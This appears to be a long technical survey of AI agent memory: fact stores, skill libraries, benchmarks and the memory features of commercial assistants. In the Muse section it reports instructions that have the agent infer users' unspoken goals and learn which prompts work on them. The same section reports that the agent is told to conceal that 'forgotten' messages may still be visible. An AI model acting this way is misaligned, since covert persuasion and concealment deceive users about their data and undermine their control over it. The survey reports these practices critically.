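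An tried to fix the problem by having the model check whether the retrieved text contained an answer before replying. With GPT-4o mini, this raised correct refusals on LoCoMo from 10.8% to about 59%, but accuracy on the 699 answerable questions fell from 44.6% to 25.6%. Knowing when to refuse depends mostly on the model that reads the retrieved text, so a newer model might do better with the same chunks.

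### Between facts and full transcripts

Some systems extract statements but stay close to the source. EMem, which Zhou and Han introduced in 2025, breaks conversations into self-contained statements that keep most of the original wording and point to the turn they came from. Its published results are strong. An tested the same kind of statement in the fixed pipeline, on the 699 LoCoMo questions with GPT-4o as the reader. These statements scored 36.5%, compared with 30.2% for ordinary extracted facts and 47.4% for chunks in the same set of runs. An left out EMem's model-based filtering of search results, so the test covers only how EMem stores text.

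Another option is to store everything and remove the noise later. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, agree that conversations are mostly padding. In LoCoMo sessions containing the evidence for an answer, 62% of turns share no words with that answer, though some of those turns still matter, such as one that says "last Saturday" when the answer is a date. Their system, Nano-Memory, keeps every turn unaltered and has a model pick out the relevant parts after the question arrives. With this method, GPT-4o mini scored an F1 of 22.66 on LoCoMo, slightly above the 21.09 it scored when it read only the correct sessions that the search had found. The drawback is an extra model call for every question.

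In *LeanMem*, Liao, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that stores stable traits as short facts, changing circumstances as dated events, and passages full of detail as a brief description with a pointer to the original conversation. With GPT-4.1 mini as both reader and judge, or with Qwen3 8B as the reader, LeanMem beat the best competing memory system on both LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S, by up to 15.1 points.

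In the travel example, LeanMem should store the move to Porto as a dated event. How it stores the flight rule depends on how the model that sorts the information classifies it. If the model classifies the rule as a stable preference, LeanMem will reduce it to a short fact and may lose the word "never". If the model classifies it as something whose exact wording matters, LeanMem will keep a pointer to the message.

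## Skill libraries written as code and instructions

A skill library stores programs or written instructions for a kind of task, which an agent loads when it meets such a task again. The travel assistant's fact memory records that its user lives in Porto, while a skill would contain the steps for rebooking a cancelled flight, including which airline page to open, what the fare rules allow and how to check that the booking went through. LoCoMo and LongMemEval do not test skills, because their questions only cover earlier conversations. The evidence on skills comes from benchmarks in which an agent carries out tasks.

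Skills also differ from the tools that a developer supplies, such as a function that searches for flights, which the agent can call but can't change. The agent or its user can add to a skill library and correct it at any time. A skill can sometimes replace a tool. Piskala describes developers who put an online service's documentation in a Markdown file for the agent to follow, instead of programming a separate tool.

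### Voyager's library of programs

An influential early skill library belonged to an agent that played Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, had GPT-4 control a character by writing programs. Voyager repeats five steps:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the character's possessions, surroundings and past successes and failures. In a desert, for example, it might propose collecting cactus before looking for iron.
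2. GPT-3.5 drafts general advice on the task. The system combines this with feedback from the game, computes an embedding and retrieves the five most relevant programs from the library.
3. GPT-4 writes a new program, which can call the retrieved ones.
4. The system runs the program in the game and returns any errors, along with messages such as one that the character needs two more planks. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task succeeded and suggests corrections. After four failed rounds, Voyager moves on to another task.
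5. If the program succeeded, GPT-3.5 describes it in words, and the system stores the program under the embedding of that description.

Because programs can call earlier programs, Voyager can build complex skills from simple ones. A program that crafts a stone shovel might call one that makes sticks, which might call one that collects wood. Voyager also tests each program before storing it, while Smallville stores reflections without a test. The test is imperfect because a language model judges the result. The model sometimes did not treat spider string as evidence that the character holding it had killed a spider.

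Wang and colleagues ran each agent three times, for up to 160 rounds of prompting per run, and counted the rounds it needed to reach each level of tools.

| Agent | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run of three) |
| Voyager without the library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |

Voyager was nearly as fast without its skill library, so most of its lead over AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, came from elsewhere. Choosing tasks at random reduced the number of items Voyager discovered by 93%, and removing the judge reduced it by 73%. The library mattered more later in the game, when the version without it stopped making progress.

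The researchers then put the character in a new world with no possessions and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, with three attempts at each. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 without it, but the library cut the average rounds per task from 26–36 to 18–21. AutoGPT failed every attempt on its own and succeeded in four when it could use Voyager's library. These are small tests of a 2023 model, but they showed that one agent could use programs that another had written.

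### Folders of instructions

The common form today is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent opens when it needs them. Anthropic introduced this format as Agent Skills in October 2025, and other companies' agents now load it too. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, describe the layout. A skill for the travel assistant might look like this:

```
rebook-flight/
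  SKILL.md
  scripts/compare_fares.py
  references/airline_rules.md
```

Only SKILL.md is compulsory. It begins with the skill's name and a one-line description, followed by the instructions.

The agent loads a skill in stages. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent first sees only the names and descriptions of the installed skills. If one seems useful, it reads the full instructions, and it opens the scripts and reference files only when it needs them. This saves a lot of context. Li and colleagues found that the median SKILL.md file, which holds a skill's instructions, is about 1,200 tokens long, so 1,000 files of that length would overflow GPT-6 Astra's context window. But if a skill's description is poor, the agent may not open the skill when it needs it.

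Li and colleagues counted about two million published skills in spring 2026, including some duplicates. Unlike Voyager's programs, a published skill does not have to record anything the agent itself has learned. A test of such skills therefore shows whether written procedures help an agent, but not whether the agent could have written them from experience.

### Human-written skills, self-written skills and none

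SkillsBench has 87 tasks in eight fields, from analysing lab data to detecting network intrusions. Each task comes with human-written skills and a program that checks the result. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and agent software, running each task three times with the skills and three times without. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

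Li and colleagues also tested self-written skills for three of the combinations. The agent wrote skills for a task in one session without solving it, then attempted the task with those skills in a fresh session. Tao and colleagues made a similar comparison on 83 of the tasks with GPT-6 Luna, running each task five times.

| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
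| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Luna | 45.5% | 42.9% | 56.4% |

Self-written skills made every agent worse. The size of the drop is uncertain, since an earlier version of SkillsBench, cited in *SoK* (2026), found an average loss of only 1.3 points. Some of the drop comes from the set-up. Li and colleagues examined 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, and in 10 of them the agent never opened the self-written skills. In some Claude Code runs, writing the skill used up the effort needed for the task. But self-written skills also rarely improved accuracy in *FinSkillBench* (2026), which tests investment tasks, even though agents loaded them in 97.7% of runs, excluding one model.

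Agents write much better skills when they can test and revise them. In Tao and colleagues' system, an agent studies records of failed attempts, changes the skill, runs the task again and submits the change to an independent reviewer. With GPT-6 Luna, the resulting skills scored 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for human-written ones. They did especially well in mathematics, but human-written skills scored higher in natural science, cybersecurity and finance. The method needs a program that can score each attempt. It also used about 8.7 million input tokens per skill, so it suits procedures that an agent will use many times. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports that self-created skills helped on another benchmark, SkillLearnBench, though less than human-written ones did.

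### Finding the right skill

SkillsBench may overstate how much skills help in ordinary use. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task that involves finding days when rivers flooded. The task's three skills name the service that supplies the water levels, give the address of the flood thresholds and include code for counting the days. Together they amount to a solution guide. Li and colleagues reject skills that contain a task's expected outputs or exact commands, but a skill can pass that check and still supply most of the method.

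Liu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 84 of the tasks while making the right skills progressively harder to find.

| Skills available to the agent | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| The task's own skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4% |
| The task's own skills, which the agent may choose to load | 51.2% |
| The task's own skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% |
| A search of about 34,000 skills that include the task's own | 40.1% |
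| The same search without the task's own skills | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

Even when only the right skills were present, Claude loaded all of them in 49% of runs. In the hardest setting, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 did slightly worse than with no skills. When the search found reasonably relevant skills, letting the agent try them out and rewrite them for the task recovered much of the loss. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark not designed around skills, searching for skills and rewriting them raised Claude's pass rate from 57.7% to 65.5%.

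A skill can also help one model and hinder another. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, tested three models in three kinds of agent software on the 87 tasks. On 32 tasks, the same skills raised the pass rate in some of the nine combinations and lowered it in others. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, because each condition had only three runs.

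One of them has a clear explanation, though. The task is to schedule exams, and the skills recommend integer programming, an exact method that is hard to set up. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running in Codex, solved the task in all three runs without the skills, once by using a simpler approximate search. With the skills, it ran out of time in all three. In one of those runs, it had left terms out of the formula and spent its time repairing the program. GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the same skills, although in one run the exact method also failed and GPT-5.5 switched to an approximate one.

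Weaker models seem to benefit least from skills. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) reports gains of up to 31.1 points for strong and mid-level models, almost none for weak ones and a loss for the weakest. But it counted only tasks on which skills had helped the strong models or, where the strong models already scored near the maximum, the mid-level models. This selection exaggerates the difference between stronger and weaker models.

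### When Metis turns a note into code

A skill can be text that the agent reads or a program that it calls. *Metis: Bridging Text and Code Memory for Self-Evolving Agents* (June 2026) compares and combines the two. (Its system is unrelated to Metis-9B, a model that keeps memories in its weights.) The tests use AppWorld, a simulated set of nine apps in which an agent carries out a user's requests. Programs then check whether the agent changed the right things.

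In the first experiment, GPT-4o worked through 90 tasks in order. After each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recorded its lessons as either text advice or a program. The researchers also built each kind of memory from all 90 tasks and tested it on those same tasks.

| Memory | Built only from earlier tasks | Built from all 90 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | – |
| Text | 73.3% | 78.9% |
| Code | 53.3% | 75.6% |

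Code memory did nearly as well as text on tasks it already covered, but worse than no memory on new tasks. Failure to transfer explains only part of the 22.3-point gap between its two scores, because the researchers removed a broken program by hand before the second test. Still, text clearly did better on new tasks. An agent can ignore the parts of a text note that don't fit the task, but it calls a program without seeing the code. GPT-4o saw only each program's name, inputs and description, and it tended to trust the result instead of checking the apps again.

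On tasks that GPT-4o solved with code skills, with text skills and with no memory, code skills cut its token use by 54% and text skills by 38%, compared with no memory. However, producing the code skills took 562 model calls, compared with 224 for the text skills.

Metis therefore starts with text and writes code only for procedures that recur. It keeps three kinds of notes: facts about the apps, common mistakes, and plans for carrying out part of a task. Only plans can become code. For each plan *p*, Metis keeps a list *B*(*p*) of the tasks for which it has selected that plan. It tries to write a program when

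|*B*(*p*)| ≥ θ

where θ is a threshold the developer sets. A task counts even if the agent failed it, because it still shows that users make this kind of request.

Suppose θ is 3 and the travel assistant selects its rebooking plan for cancelled flights to Madrid, Paris and Rome. A model then receives the plan and the three requests, but not the records of what the agent did, which might contain mistakes or details specific to one trip. The model writes small functions that take inputs such as the destination and date, and each function must be useful for at least two structurally different requests. Metis checks that a function compiles together with any others it calls. If it doesn't, the model gets one chance to repair it. After Metis accepts a function, it empties the list and starts counting again.

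The researchers tested the parts of this design on AppWorld's development tasks, again with GPT-4o as the agent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing the memories.

| Memory | Accuracy | Tokens per task | Tokens to build the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 74,400 | 0 |
| Text only | 62.3% | 55,600 | 4.96 million |
| Code only | 60.2% | 58,700 | 4.89 million |
| Both, writing code after every task | 63.2% | 49,900 | 11.6 million |
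| Both, waiting for a plan to recur | 66.7% | 54,500 | 7.9 million |

The combination scored highest, and waiting for a plan to recur improved accuracy while using fewer resources to build the memory. The set of tasks is small, so differences of three or four points could be due to chance. The code-only version had no plans to count, so it had to write code after every task, and its score doesn't show how well carefully selected code would do alone. On AppWorld's standard test set, the full system raised accuracy from 51.8% to 60.1%.

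### What reading a program doesn't reveal

Both text notes and stored programs are open to inspection, but a person can understand every line of a program without knowing what it will do in a new situation. Suppose the travel assistant has saved this function after a successful rebooking:

```python
def rebook(destination, date):
    flights = search_flights(destination, date)
    return book(min(flights, key=lambda f: f.departure))
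```

The skill searches for flights and books the earliest one. This works in the afternoon, when only later flights remain. If the assistant runs it for the following day, it will probably book a morning flight, which the user has forbidden. No line is wrong, and a reviewer would spot the problem only by thinking of that case or knowing the user's rule. An agent that sees only the description "rebooks a cancelled flight" has even less information.

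In a real example from SkillsBench, one task asks for the mass of a scanned object. The agent wrote itself a skill which stated that the scan's coordinates were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. In both runs, the agent used the script without question and gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The human-written skill included a warning against assuming millimetres. But ten days after the runs, the benchmark's maintainers changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading as well. A reader could see the conversion in the agent's skill but could not tell from it which unit was right.

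Metis's compilation check wouldn't catch either problem, since both programs run. Developers need to test stored programs on varied inputs and compare the results with what they wanted. Tao and colleagues also recommend reviewing what a skill does and when it activates before deploying it, because an agent may run the skill's scripts without asking the user. Readable code helps most after a test fails, because a developer can find the assumption about millimetres and change it.

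### Skills trained into weights

Some researchers want to move skills out of the prompt and into the model's weights. *SKILL0* (2026) argues that a model following written instructions has not learned the skill, because "competence resides in the context, not in the model". The practical arguments are that the agent would no longer have to read the instructions every time, or risk failing to open them.

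*Skill-to-LoRA* (Zhang and Qi, 2026) directly compared skills written as text with skills trained into LoRA adapters. Zhang and Qi had a language model read each skill and write example responses, then trained a separate adapter for each skill on those examples. At run time, the system loaded the adapter for the task's skill instead of the written instructions. Qwen3.6-27B attempted 210 software tasks covering 21 skills, and programs checked the results.

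| How the model received the skill | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No skill | 59 of 210 |
| Full text in the prompt | 54 of 210 |
| LoRA adapter | 65 of 210 |

The adapters also used 6.6% fewer tokens per step than the full text. Of the 21 skills Zhang and Qi chose, seven had improved results as text in the original benchmark and the other 14 had made no difference, so they did not pick skills that were bad for text. But the whole skill was in the prompt at every step instead of being loaded in stages, and the agent had only 32,000 tokens of context, so long instructions left less room for the task. The agent completed only six more tasks with the adapters than with no skill, which could be chance. The result is a reason to take trained skills seriously, but it doesn't show that they beat text in an agent with staged loading and a much larger context window.

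Training can also make a model neglect the skills that remain as text. In *SkillCore*, Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026) collected 3.35 million records of real agent use and found that the agent had successfully loaded a skill and then acted in only 3.2% of them. They trained general procedures, such as debugging, into two Qwen models and left skills that depend on private information or particular systems as text. When they trained Qwen3 8B only on the general procedures, the share of test cases in which it called a text skill it needed fell from 50.0% to 13.2%. Adding examples of skill use to the training data restored the share to 52.6%. With that mixture, Qwen3 8B scored 42.8% higher on general tasks than its untrained version, and Qwen2.5 72B scored 7.3% higher, with Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. The untrained models received no skill text in this test, so the gains show that the training worked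 but not that storing these skills in weights is better than supplying them as text.

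## Memory features in products

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta's Muse all let people read at least some of what the assistant has recorded about them. Besides this text, most of these products can draw on old conversations, files or email. The companies explain what users can see and change in much more detail than how a memory gets into the prompt.

### ChatGPT: from a list of notes to a background summary

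With its older memory feature, ChatGPT adds separate items to a list during a conversation, such as the user's diet or a planned trip. OpenAI calls these items saved memories. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, says that the feature relied on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember something, and that the items tended to go out of date. For example, if a user mentioned in passing that she had moved from Lisbon to Porto, her list might still have included "Lives in Lisbon".

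The newer memory comes from a background process called dreaming, which draws on many past chats and rewrites what ChatGPT keeps about the user. The first version, in April 2025, supplemented the saved list. The 2026 version can replace the list, although some users can still switch back. In OpenAI's example, a memory that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes, after the trip, a memory that the user went there.

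*Memory in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for the feature, explains that ChatGPT looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve a response, so it doesn't search the history every time. Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can also use files and connected apps such as Gmail. The page doesn't explain whether ChatGPT puts the rewritten memory into every prompt or retrieves parts of it.

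Users can read a summary of the memories and correct it by typing or by highlighting a passage. OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or drawn from sources that aren't displayed individually. A list of sources can appear below a response, but it may also be incomplete. The Singapore example suggests that the underlying memories are sentences, but neither document specifies their format.

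The wording of an instruction like "never book me on a morning flight" matters. OpenAI's older help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind, because ChatGPT doesn't retain every detail when it draws on past chats. Custom instructions look even safer, since the user writes them and no model has to paraphrase them.

The software developer Simon Willison inferred that ChatGPT's 2025 history memory left out the model's own replies. If he was right, the assistant's mistakes were less likely to carry over into the next chat, but ChatGPT could not have used that memory to answer "Which restaurant did you recommend last weekend?" OpenAI has since changed the system, so the inference may no longer hold.

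### Claude: short files by topic

Claude used to summarise a user's chats every 24 hours and use the summary as context for each new conversation outside a project. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced this for most users with short files on individual topics, which Claude writes during the conversation (Anthropic, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*). Some Enterprise customers still have the older version. If the travel assistant's user mentions Porto in one chat, Claude can use that in the next chat without her asking it to remember. She can open, edit or delete each file in the settings.

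On paid plans, Claude can also search a user's old conversations. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, these searches appear in the chat as tool calls, and citations link to the conversations Claude used. Users can therefore see when an answer came from an old chat rather than a topic file. Each project has its own memory, and searches don't cross between projects. The help page doesn't say whether Claude loads every topic file at the start of a chat or selects a few.

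By default, Claude doesn't save information about sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics. Users can allow this, and Claude then shows a notice each time it does so. It never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even on request.

The rules for organisations are less clear. Anthropic tells customers that the owner of a company account can't view a member's individual memories, but also that administrators can export all memory. Anthropic logs when an owner switches memory on or off for the company, but not when members edit their memories. A company could find out when someone changed "Lisbon" to "Porto" from the git history in Letta's file memory, but not from Anthropic's logs.

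### Gemini: saved statements, past chats and connected apps

Users can type statements for Gemini to keep, such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes", or ask it to remember something during a chat. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes how to edit, delete or switch off this saved information. A response that uses the information usually has a label, but Google warns that the label is sometimes wrong.

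A separate setting, on by default, lets Gemini use key details and preferences from past chats. Another feature, Personal Intelligence, adds data from Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Search and YouTube. In March 2026, Google offered it to adults in the United States who paid for an AI plan. They could switch it off for a single chat, but Gemini could still use that chat to personalise later ones unless it was a temporary chat.

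In its description of Personal Intelligence, Google doesn't say whether Gemini writes a profile from all this material or searches it afresh for each question. Google tells users who want to remove a fact to delete every chat and disconnect every app that contains it. Those instructions suggest but don't confirm that Gemini doesn't keep any separate profile after its sources are removed.

### Muse and Dots

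Muse is a personal agent that Meta released in September 2026. It can read a user's messages and email and carry out errands such as cancelling subscriptions. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a computer in Meta's cloud that other users' agents can't access. Much of what outsiders know about Muse's memory comes from TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), which analysed the agent's internal instructions. Meta didn't dispute the findings.

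Every hour, Muse updates pages about the user and the people who appear in her chats, messages and email, including people who don't use Muse. The pages cover how she met them, what interests they share and what they have argued about. Every night, Muse also analyses the day's conversations, with instructions to infer goals the user has "not said out loud" and to learn which prompts work on her. The instructions include an example note that a user responds better to short nudges after 10 p.m. These inferences are reflections in the Smallville sense and carry the same risk of being wrong.

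Muse stores its notes as Markdown files, which users can browse and export. They can also open session logs and the instructions, so Muse exposes more of its workings than ChatGPT's summary does. According to TIME, most users probably don't know this. TIME doesn't describe how Muse chooses which pages to put in the prompt.

Some of what Muse learns leaves the virtual machine. Muse is instructed to share useful lessons after removing names and other identifying details. Meta told TIME that it uses these lessons to improve the product and doesn't pass them directly between users' machines. Meta may already have a lesson drawn from a note by the time a user deletes it.

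OpenAI launched its own always-on personal agents, called Dots, on September 29, 2026 (*Introducing dots*). Each Dot runs on GPT-6 Astra and has its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). A Dot could keep notes there as files, as Muse does, but having a computer doesn't mean that it does, or that its user could read them.

### Deleting a memory and its sources

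If a user wants her assistant to forget that she lived in Lisbon, deleting the line she can see in its memory may not be enough, because the assistant may still be able to get the fact from another source.

| Assistant | Text she can open | What else it may use | How to remove the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Memory summary or saved memories | Past chats, files, connected apps | Delete the memory, the chats and any copies in files or apps |
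| Claude | Topic files | Past chats, on paid plans | Delete the entry and the chats |
| Gemini | Saved information | Past chats, connected apps | Delete the entry and the chats, and disconnect the app |
| Muse | Markdown files and session logs | Messages and email it can read | Tell Muse to forget it, though the original message may remain |

ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes a fact less likely to come up but doesn't delete its source. Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats either, so ChatGPT may recreate the memory from them if the user turns it back on. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Even with memory off, OpenAI allows limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

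The older version of Claude's memory removed deleted conversations from its summary within 24 hours. In the new version, a topic entry remains after the user deletes the chat it came from, so the user has to delete both.

Muse has instructions not to mention that the original messages may still be visible after it has "forgotten" something. Readable files helped with oversight here because Meta stores those instructions where users can open them. But a user who only talks to Muse wouldn't learn about them.

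### Tests of ChatGPT's memory

*LongMemEval* (2024) compared two commercial assistants, ChatGPT and Coze, a platform for building chatbots, with GPT-4o reading the conversations directly. Both assistants also ran on GPT-4o. The test used 97 questions about histories of three to six sessions. *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) reports the results.

| What answered | Accuracy | Questions correct |
|---|---|---|
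| GPT-4o, reading the history | 0.918 | 89 of 97 |
| ChatGPT, using its memory | 0.577 | 56 of 97 |
| Coze, using its memory | 0.330 | 32 of 97 |

ChatGPT usually recorded the evidence early on but often altered it later when it compressed the history, whereas most of Coze's errors came from recording nothing from some sessions. In the travel example, ChatGPT might have noted the flight rule in March and lost the word "never" in a later rewrite, while Coze might not have noted the rule at all.

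The gaps are too large to blame on chance, but Kfir and Kfir caution that the test compared whole systems and didn't isolate the loss of content between writing and reading. The histories were also short enough for GPT-4o to read easily. It did far worse on the much longer histories of LongMemEval-S, so a product could not have reached 0.918 just by loading a year of chats. The test also predates dreaming and used a version of ChatGPT memory that OpenAI has since rebuilt.

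OpenAI used its own questions to test whether ChatGPT, with the rebuilt memory, recalls facts about the user, follows preferences such as a vegetarian diet, and takes account of the passage of time. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports the scores.

| Ability | 2025 memory | 2026 memory |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
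| Staying accurate over time | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The Decoder also gives a preference score of 31.4%, presumably for the 2024 version. These gains are large, but some may come from better answering models if OpenAI didn't use the same model throughout. OpenAI compared ChatGPT's memory only with earlier versions, so the scores don't show how close it comes to a model that reads the relevant chats in full. Even the 2026 version failed a quarter of the questions about time and more than a quarter of those about preferences.

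### When a memory makes an assistant too personal

Memory can also do harm when an assistant uses it too often. An assistant that has recorded a user's love of museums might bring them up in every conversation, even one about her tax return. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the over-personalization tax and presents a benchmark that measures it alongside ordinary personalization. The project's leader works at Meta, which has an interest in the subject.

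The benchmark has 200 users, whose activity comes from more than a million anonymised social-media events. Most are implicit, such as lingering on a post or scrolling past it. GPT-5.5 expanded the events into calendars, chatbot conversations and posts across six services. Each history averages about 400,000 tokens, more than three times as long as one in LongMemEval-S. The researchers accepted a long-term preference only if many separate events supported it, and they distinguished lasting interests from those that end after a trip or a purchase. Agents have to recommend posts, act on the user's behalf and judge when to leave out personal details.

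Jiang and colleagues found that adding a memory module made agents substantially more efficient, but it increased over-personalization for some models and reduced it for others. A company therefore can't assume that a memory module that works well with one model will work as well with another.

They also tested memories that an agent repeatedly condenses as it works through a long history. These tended to lose information from the middle of the history, much as models do when they read a long prompt. Other consolidated text profiles could have the same problem, since a profile can be short, current and easy to read and still omit months of the user's life. Extracted facts aren't repeatedly rewritten if the system leaves old entries alone, but they depend on the extractor capturing each fact the first time.

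### What adoption shows about competitiveness

The leading companies have put readable text memories into products with very large numbers of users, so text is at least good enough to sell. The computing power it needs is manageable, though not trivial. OpenAI had to cut the amount used for dreaming by a factor of about five before it could offer the feature to free users.

Companies' adoption of text memory is weak evidence that it is more accurate than latent or weight memory, because they have other reasons to choose it. One is privacy. Enforcing Claude's rule against saving immigration status requires recognising what an entry is about, and users need to be able to delete a single entry. Both are far easier with sentences than with arrays of numbers. Readable notes can also win users' trust. David Singleton, one of Meta's AI leaders, said the company wants people to see the files Muse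 writes.

Text also remains usable after a change of model, whereas vectors generally work only with the model that produced them or one trained to read them. When Anthropic moved users to the new memory, it told anyone who found something missing to export the old memory and paste it back into Claude. Google's *Make the switch* helps users move text between competing products by giving them a prompt to paste into another company's assistant, which writes a summary of their preferences that they can paste into Gemini. No engineer has to convert the summary, though the other assistant may leave things out of it.

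Text also takes much less storage than full KV caches. Kfir and Kfir estimate that a user who exchanges 30,000 tokens a day with an assistant produces about 49 megabytes of text a year. Saving the KV caches for the same conversations would take between 0.34 and 3.6 terabytes, depending on the model, which is at least 7,000 times as much. More compressed forms of latent memory would need far less, so this is a drawback only of full caches.

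A product that displays its memory as readable text may not store it that way. A company could store a user's history as vectors and have a model write a summary of it for the settings page, and the user would have no easy way to tell.

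## How text memories score

*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (November 2026) compares SOMEM, in which an agent organises its own Markdown files, with six other text memories and the full-context baseline. It uses the same reader and judge throughout.

### How SOMEM works

SOMEM keeps every message unchanged in Source records. The model writes Topic documents from these records, and can split, merge and rewrite the documents as it learns more. Each statement in a Topic document has a footnote with the date of the event and a pointer to the messages it came from. The model also copies standing instructions and lasting preferences into a small file called Core, which is included in every prompt. Before accepting an edit, the program checks that every pointer leads to a real message. It then uses the documents to build a timeline, an index of links and a list of recent entries.

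A Topic document for the travel assistant's user might state that she lived in Lisbon and moved to Porto in June, with a footnote for each message. Her rule about morning flights belongs in Core. If the model shortened it there to "prefers afternoon flights", her original message would still be in the Source records, but the assistant would have to look it up.

When asked a question, the agent searches by keyword or embedding, opens files and follows pointers until it is ready to answer. On LoCoMo, this took almost five model calls per question.

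### Results with one writer and one reader

GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning effort set to none, built every memory and answered every question, and GPT-4o mini judged the answers. Besides LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S, the test used BEAM-100K, which has 400 questions about 20 conversations of roughly 100,000 tokens each. BEAM covers ten abilities, including summarising and resolving contradictions. The judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each item on a question's checklist, and the score is the average.

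| What GPT-6 Luna answered from | LoCoMo, 1,540 questions | LongMemEval-S, 500 questions | BEAM-100K, 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOMEM | 88.96% | 76.50% | 54.02% |
| E-mem | 86.30% | 65.20% | 43.36% |
| Full context | 84.22% | 65.80% | 50.92% |
| Mem0 | 80.32% | 72.80% | 49.00% |
| LightMem | 77.99% | 74.50% | 43.54% |
| Nemori | 72.53% | 66.40% | 47.96% |
| A-Mem | 60.06% | 62.80% | 50.51% |
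| MemoryOS | 56.23% | 53.00% | 47.96% |

(E-mem goes back to stretches of the original dialogue before answering, LightMem retrieves extracted facts, Nemori keeps what a model would not have predicted, and MemoryOS moves memories between short-, medium- and long-term stores.)

SOMEM was the only memory system that beat full context on all three benchmarks. But its makers ran the test, and its lead over LightMem on LongMemEval-S is only 10 questions out of 500, which could be chance. The LongMemEval-S results by question type also show that the systems have very different strengths.

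| Type of question | SOMEM | Full context | Mem0 | LightMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something the user said | 98.57% | 90.00% | 91.43% | 92.86% |
| Something the assistant said | 99.11% | 96.43% | 76.79% | 25.00% |
| The user's preferences | 73.33% | 53.33% | 73.33% | 86.67% |
| Facts from several sessions | 58.65% | 51.13% | 60.90% | 75.56% |
| Changed facts | 77.56% | 92.31% | 91.03% | 91.67% |
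| Dates and times | 73.31% | 42.11% | 62.41% | 71.80% |

SOMEM almost never missed a question about a single remark, because the agent could go back to the original messages. LightMem presumably keeps little of what the assistant said, but it did best on facts from several sessions, where short statements are easy to combine. SOMEM's weak point was facts that had changed, such as the move to Porto. It keeps the old statement as well as the new one, and GPT-6 Luna may sometimes have answered from the old one. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as both writer and reader, SOMEM answered 91.03% of these questions correctly and 90.20% of all 500, so a better model can largely avoid the problem.

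On BEAM-100K, the differences between abilities are less certain, because each ability has only 40 questions.

| Ability | SOMEM | Full context | Best other memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting information | 73.70% | 82.86% | 76.82% (A-Mem) |
| Reasoning across sessions | 51.53% | 50.25% | 60.49% (MemoryOS) |
| Reasoning about time | 53.75% | 41.25% | 41.25% (A-Mem) |
| Handling changed facts | 48.75% | 50.00% | 58.75% (Mem0) |
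| Resolving contradictions | 36.56% | 25.63% | 51.56% (E-mem) |
| Putting events in order | 46.84% | 36.95% | 43.99% (Mem0) |
| Following instructions | 73.75% | 56.25% | 73.75% (Nemori) |
| Following preferences | 85.62% | 84.38% | 86.88% (Mem0) |
| Summarising | 45.94% | 49.14% | 44.72% (Nemori) |
| Abstention | 23.75% | 32.50% | 42.50% (MemoryOS) |

Abstention is again a weakness. SOMEM scored lower on it than full context did, perhaps because an agent that keeps searching is more likely to find something that looks like an answer.

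### What the organised notes add

SOMEM's makers then blocked access to one part of the finished memory at a time and repeated the LoCoMo test.

| What the agent could not use | LoCoMo accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.96% |
| Core | 88.96% |
| Index of links | 88.05% |
| Timeline | 87.99% |
| List of recent entries | 87.66% |
| Topic documents | 86.04% |
| Source records | 80.32% |

Only the last two drops are too large to be chance. Removing the original messages lowered the score by 8.6 points, three times as much as removing the notes the model had written about them. The notes helped mostly with questions that combine several turns, where accuracy fell from 83.33% to 76.95% without them. Core made no difference overall, but LoCoMo has no questions about standing instructions, which Core is meant to handle.

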